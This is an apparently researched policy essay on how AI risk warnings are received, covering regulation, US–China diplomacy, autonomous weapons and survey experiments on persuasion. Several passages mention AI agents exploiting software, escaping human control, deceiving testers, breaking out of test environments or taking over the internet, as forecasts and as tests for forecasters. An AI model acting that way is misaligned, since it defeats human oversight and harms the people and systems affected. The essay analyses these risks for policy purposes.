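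This warning concerned a specific weakness that other experts could check, and it went to people whose job was to fix it. They could respond without slowing AI down or giving up anything they valued. But the agency has so far only passed the warning on by urging others to act. Upgrading encryption means replacing software in a great many places, and most of the organisations that must do this are not run by cryptographers.

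Other forms of misuse are harder to fix this way. Dawn Song, who leads AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment on the July statement that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Each weakness has to be repaired separately, and attackers can exploit any that is missed. Amodei also fears that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, a threat that software updates can't fix.

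### The sceptics' case

Some of the best-known sceptics of AI catastrophe accept that AI is improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect rapid progress to continue. They argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will. Two of them made a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

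Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly overlook these trials. Kapoor and colleagues do not assume the trials must take this long, and they want researchers to ask how to make them faster. They think many of the AI industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake as the industry, which is to assume that capabilities alone will decide what happens.

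Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer, on which AI has made rapid progress, and open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This bears directly on Amodei's first reason for slowing down. Both sides could be right for now, since AI can greatly speed up human researchers without being able to replace them. Their views would conflict if AI began to choose good research questions by itself, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests to see whether that happens.

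The bottleneck argument explains why Todd's forecasters could be wrong about capability and right about the economy. It is less reassuring about misuse and loss of control. A hospital has to change its procedures before AI can improve its treatments, but a criminal can use AI to attack the hospital's computers without waiting for those changes. Hacking is also the kind of task at which AI improves fastest, because an attacker can tell at once whether a break-in has worked.

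Kapoor and colleagues would accept part of this. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient instead of relying on companies to make every model safe. They agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. They therefore disagree with Amodei mostly about which change the evidence requires.

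### Who gains from the warnings?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself. He argued that compliance costs are fixed, so large companies can absorb them but businesses with many small custom models cannot.

A law can avoid this by exempting small developers. The original FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, had requirements that varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. An exemption that satisfied Sacks would leave those models unregulated.

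Other critics share his suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. Karpf supports regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself.

The best evidence for the charge is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. The bill would also have overridden state laws. Anthropic had broadly opposed doing this, and says it opposes it unless strict federal rules replace the state laws. The November proposals are tougher, so either the company changed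 its mind or its public position and its lobbying had diverged.

The danger could still be real. Amodei's commercial motive is a reason to give his opinion less weight, but lawmakers can check much of his evidence against other sources. For example, METR, an independent group that tests AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's share prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is poor evidence of sincerity because companies selling shares have a legal incentive to list everything that might go wrong.

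The people giving these warnings have also damaged their own credibility. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that lawmakers were tired of hearing about prosperity and doom from the same people, sometimes at the same event. Even Mowshowitz (2026), who takes the dangers seriously, complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opens with AI's great potential and asserts, without arguing for it, that all will be well if everyone does their job.

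Late disclosure did more harm. Amodei attended a White House meeting in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete. That may be true, but a company asking for compulsory incident reporting had a strong reason to report its own incidents early.

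### Washington and Beijing

Two days after Amodei's September essay, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and the efforts to limit it a "SICK conspiracy". He said he was a sufficient guardrail himself, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

Trump's position then shifted. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House that called for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". In early October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind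 China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

On a literal reading of these statements, the President did not believe the warnings in September, and by November he believed them but had changed little in response. His administration has done more than that. The task force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also write that one of the bills now before Congress would in effect put the administration's current practice into law by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model.

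Congress has been slower. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lawmakers of both parties told reporters that AI needed more guardrails. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Senator Mark Warner. Congress acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic, but only after the harm had begun.

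In early December members of Congress were considering three serious proposals, none of which had become law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
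| MONITOR Act | Requires government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended harm |

American politicians often argue that strict rules would hand the lead to China. Chinese official opinion now slightly weakens that argument. In November an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. However, the essay does not set policy, and Chinese companies are still trying to catch up.

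Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The most concrete result so far is a channel for reporting AI incidents, which the two governments had set up after an earlier meeting in September. Such a channel can stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it does not let either government check how fast the other is developing AI.

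### Autonomous weapons

The warning about autonomous weapons is older than the others. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter predicting that such weapons would be feasible within years and calling for a ban on offensive ones beyond meaningful human control. Governments had already decided in 2013 to discuss the subject at the United Nations in Geneva, under a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement.

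In 2019 governments endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty by 2026. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

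Governments have taken autonomous weapons seriously enough to keep developing them, so disbelief cannot explain 13 years of delay. Governments disagree about whether new rules should restrict these weapons. Compliance would also be hard to check, since a drone that waits for a human order and one that does not may differ only in their software.

After the Shenzhen talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. It would address the researchers' warning if "involved" meant that an officer approves every target, but the word could also mean that an officer only switches the weapon on in the morning.

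### How to tell whether a warning has been heeded

The absence of a disaster would be weak evidence that a warning was heeded, since the warning might have been a false alarm. Better evidence would be a company or government making a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made, early enough to make a difference.

| Warning | Position in December 2026 | What would show that somebody had heeded it |
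|---|---|---|
| Speed | Widely believed, mostly after the event | Governments set deadlines that allow for faster progress than they expect |
| Loss of control | Companies and some lawmakers want change, but most action is voluntary | An outside evaluator's findings stop or delay a model that a company wanted to use |
| Misuse | Experts have begun work on encryption | Organisations replace weak encryption before anyone can break it |
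| Autonomous weapons | Governments have agreed to write rules | A major military power gives up or alters a weapon because of them |

The next test is the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors. A company could easily meet it and still show the auditors very little. The auditors' reports, and how the company responds to a bad one, will matter more than the number of contracts it signs.

Passing a law might not be enough either, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, about ten months after the end of the period in which Amodei fears a group of AI agents could take over the internet.

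## What the history and the experiments imply for communicating AI risk

Many people who warn about AI compare it with nuclear weapons, but the two differ in important ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often note that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that inspectors would find software harder to monitor than uranium. Governments also agree less about AI's dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

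Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful because it gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states, examples of what failed, and precedents for proposals that would otherwise sound absurd, such as international ownership of a key resource. But Hatz included only works that used the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so the sample probably left out scholars who found the comparison useless.

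The harder problem is that the nuclear age happened only once. International control may have failed in 1946 because of Stalin, Baruch's conditions or American secrecy, and nobody can rerun the negotiations to find out. Submarines and bombers add cases, but historians remember them partly because they make good stories, so they may not be typical.

People can also use nuclear history to support very different policies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. They conclude that states should threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter one another from seeking dominance. Other writers in Hatz's review draw on the same period to argue for reviving international control. The Rutherford story is also weaker evidence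 than it seems, because physicists have been right to dismiss many other ideas.

### Who warns, and who would be harmed

Many of the best-known people warning about AI build and sell it. Bloch did not make rifles, and the physicists of 1945 had built the bomb but had nothing to sell. The closest parallel is the British Air Staff, who persuaded ministers with an exaggerated forecast about their own weapon. The leaders of AI companies therefore have a better chance than Bloch of persuading a government, but their forecasts need more checking.

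Outsiders can do some of that checking because anyone can test a released model, whereas the Franck report was secret until after the war. But companies keep their most capable models to themselves for a time, and the most serious warnings are about those models.

The biggest difference is that an AI accident could harm the country that caused it. A state that built the first atomic bombs mainly endangered its enemies. In the simple game about nuclear weapons, each state did better by building whatever its rival did. Now let *q* be the chance that one state's AI project ends in a catastrophe, and count a catastrophe as −6 for both states. If only A builds, it can expect

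4(1 − q) − 6q = 4 − 10q

Joint restraint is worth 3, so A gains nothing by building alone once *q* is above 10%. If B builds anyway, A can expect −6q by holding back and 7(1 − q)² − 6 by joining in, because both projects then have to go well. Holding back is better if

−6q > 7(1 − q)² − 6, which means q > 1/7, or about 14%

Above that level, a state that believes the warning should restrain itself even if it doesn't trust its rival at all. A government that puts *q* at 2% will still build. Evidence about loss of control could therefore change policy in a way that evidence about the bomb's power could not. The payoffs are invented, and the calculation assumes that both projects are equally dangerous, whereas officials may well think their own engineers are more careful than the other side's.

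### Experiments with AI warnings

A single warning can change what people say they believe, at least for an hour or so. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 97 Americans to read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards the readers had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results on fear of losing control were inconclusive. The drop in confidence is awkward for companies that warn of catastrophe and then propose testing as a remedy.

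The wording seems to matter less than the content. Another 718 people in the same study read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described the systems in human terms, such as by saying they "think", and others did not. The difference had little or no effect on most of the opinions Hou and colleagues measured.

In one small survey, newcomers to AI risk changed their minds more than experts did. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard by Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 points. None of the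 ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the speaker was one of the study's two authors, and there was no control group.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each one of four texts to read. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

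Many of these experts were unfamiliar with the argument they were judging. Some 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the reason could be that people who are already worried read more about safety.

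Campaigners have also tried to find out which dangers move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked which were the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on a British trial with 3,467 adults in which extinction was also the least mobilising theme.

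These rankings show which message people prefer, but not whether the least popular one has any effect. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for broader rules on AI. That concern could just as easily create demand for retraining grants, which would do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

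One way around this is to connect present dangers to future ones. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as harm to children, moving on to the attack on Hugging Face, and ending with future catastrophe. The firm reports that this sequence worked with conservative and liberal men and women. Focus groups can suggest a promising message but can't measure how many people it would persuade.

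The choice of messenger may matter less to the public than to officials. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans on AI's environmental effects. Positive or negative framing affected support for regulation, but it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. By contrast, Meyer and his colleagues found that foreign-policy officials listened mainly to people they knew and trusted.

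The best experiment on officials tested how to get their attention. Researchers working with an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices and counted who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories drew as much engagement as expert information. But a click shows only that someone in the office noticed the email, and nobody seems to have tested whether a warning about AI changes how a legislator votes.

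These studies also don't show how long any effect lasts, because Hou and colleagues, Kestin and Soares, and Field all questioned people soon after they had read or heard the warning.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. Hoes and Gilardi tested this objection in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

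The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk, compared with the control group. The values in the last column are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, and those below 0.05 count as significant.

| Belief measured | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
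| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would be serious | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects on beliefs about immediate harm are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which disappeared in the third. People in every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

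This is good evidence about individual readers, but a person can worry about two risks at once more easily than an institution can make time for both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics who say that talk of extinction has diverted these resources also need to show that the talk caused the diversion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the rush of investment in AI, in which ChatGPT made investors enthusiastic and their spending then made other people afraid.

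### Advice for people who warn

Bloch and Mitchell both lost listeners who accepted much of what they said about weapons, because each had tied his forecast to an unwelcome political demand. People who warn about AI should make it possible to accept the forecast without the remedy. A senator who thinks a pause would help China may still agree that AI agents could escape control, and vote for outside testing. Separating the forecast from the remedy also makes it harder for one party to dismiss the forecast as the other's propaganda. Schiff observes in *How new issues become polarized* that early American policymaking on AI looked bipartisan but may not stay that way. People who warn about AI should still propose a remedy, since Einstein's letter combined a forecast with a request and eventually worked.

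A warning should also say when the harm may come and what would prove the warner wrong. Martin and Bellinger accurately described the attack on Pearl Harbor in advance, but without a date the Navy could not keep up the patrols they wanted. Amodei gave a period, March to September 2027, for his fear that AI agents could take over the internet. But he wrote only that they *could*, so he would not be refuted if no takeover happened in that period. He might add that he would change his mind if outside evaluators released the newest agents into a realistic test network and the agents repeatedly failed to spread. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes similar tests, such as whether AI systems "materially" improve their own training without human oversight, though someone would first have to put a number on "materially". The CIA's forecast that the Soviet Union would get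 the bomb in 1953 is a reason to be careful with dates, since a precise date that is too late can reassure people who ought to be preparing.

Probabilities help only if the warner says what they depend on. Kestin and Soares asked about a world in which companies go ahead largely unimpeded. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% in that world and at 5% if governments step in, and thinks there is a 60% chance that they will. The overall probability is

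0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%

That person could honestly give either 50% or 23% as an answer, and a newspaper could report the two figures as a disagreement. The useful figure for a minister is the 45-point difference that government action would make. The vague warnings about Rwanda are a reason to give numbers, but the Air Staff's estimate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs is a reason not to, because other departments relied on it without being able to check it.

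Recipients also need something they can do. Ministers who feared bombing could order shelters and fighters, while Bloch offered generals no option except giving up war. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, found majority support for measures to make AI safer, as opposed to a ban or no rules at all, so moderate proposals have an audience. But the warner may not know the best remedy. Fisher, Scott and Conan Doyle all proposed answers to the submarine, and none thought of convoys for merchant ships. A warner who is unsure can ask for an inquiry with a deadline. The MAUD committee was a small first step of this kind, and its work led from a memorandum to a programme.

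If a precaution is safe only when rivals take it too, the warner should address the rivals together. Bohr and Stimson both saw this about the bomb. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement on AI came from competing companies, which made it harder to dismiss as one firm's attempt to hold back the others. Addressing rivals together is not enough, as the Baruch plan showed. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that rivals will not think a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. They also argue that the later nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Other precautions, such as better encryption, are worth taking whatever rivals do, and warners should urge them without waiting for a treaty.

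Warners should disclose what they stand to gain, because officials will look for it anyway. A critic in Undark asks why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggests that talking about a hypothetical threat is easier for AI companies than dealing with present harms. Such suspicion is reasonable, given that the Air Staff stood to gain from frightening forecasts. But disclosure can give opponents an excuse to ignore the evidence. Bloch was open about wanting peace, and General Webber attacked him for that instead of answering his figures. Disclosure works better when someone with no stake in the outcome can check the claims, as METR did after the attack on Hugging Face.

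### Waiting for an accident

Some people think that only a visible accident will persuade governments to act. Public interest follows events. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Hiroshima is the strongest historical support for this view. Hatz recounts that in the years around it, governments seriously discussed proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme.

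Stalin responded to Hiroshima by ordering an all-out bomb programme. An AI accident that revealed a powerful new capability might likewise make other countries hurry to get it. People can also agree that an event was important but disagree about what it means. Airmen and admirals drew opposite conclusions from the sinking of the Ostfriesland, and most European observers of the slaughter in Manchuria came home still believing in the bayonet.

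The accident would also have to be the right size, large enough to alarm a legislature but small enough to recover from. Suppose $1 billion of damage would alarm Congress and $1 trillion would be beyond repair. The second figure is 1,000 times the first, or about ten doublings. If the worst damage AI could do doubles every four months, there are about 40 months in which an accident of the right size could happen and governments could respond. If it doubles every month, there are about ten months, less than the 18 months that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take to start. Nobody knows the real rate, and there may be no accident of the right size.

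A safer idea is to let people imagine the harm in detail before it happens. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story about a future danger in their own lives. It was tested in two experiments on subjects other than AI risk: science funding (1,007 people) and the security of satellites against cyberattack (894 people). Some participants wrote such a story, some read an expert's story, and the rest used the system to write about something unrelated. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one's own made the danger feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Support for the relevant policies rose by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites.

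The two dangers came to feel almost equally close, but the effect on policy support was more than three times as large for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less politically divisive. If they are right, this method would work best on AI before the political parties settle into opposing positions.

### Crying wolf

People have been warning about AI for years without a catastrophe. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics can reasonably say that each such episode makes the next warning less believable. The research on tornadoes suggests that this effect is real but limited.

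Three years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a warning that disaster is imminent, but almost no evidence against a warning of a small annual risk. Suppose a minister thinks it equally likely that AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and that it has no chance. After three quiet years, the probability that the 1% estimate is right falls only from 50% to 49%. If the warning had been of a 50% chance each year, the probability that it was right would fall from 50% to 11%.

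This reply is logically sound, but a bad forecaster could use it for decades. People who warn of a rare disaster should therefore also predict smaller events that would happen sooner if their warning is right, such as AI agents deceiving their testers or breaking out of a test environment. Listeners can then judge the forecasters by whether those events happen.

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, argues instead that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. That is right about attention, which takes fairly little effort, but an outcome has to be more likely to justify expensive precautions.

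People who issue warnings can limit the damage from a failed prediction by admitting when they were wrong. If AI agents still can't take over the internet by the end of September 2027, Amodei should say whether precautions prevented it, whether he was too early, or whether he misjudged the danger. If he doesn't, critics will offer their own explanation.
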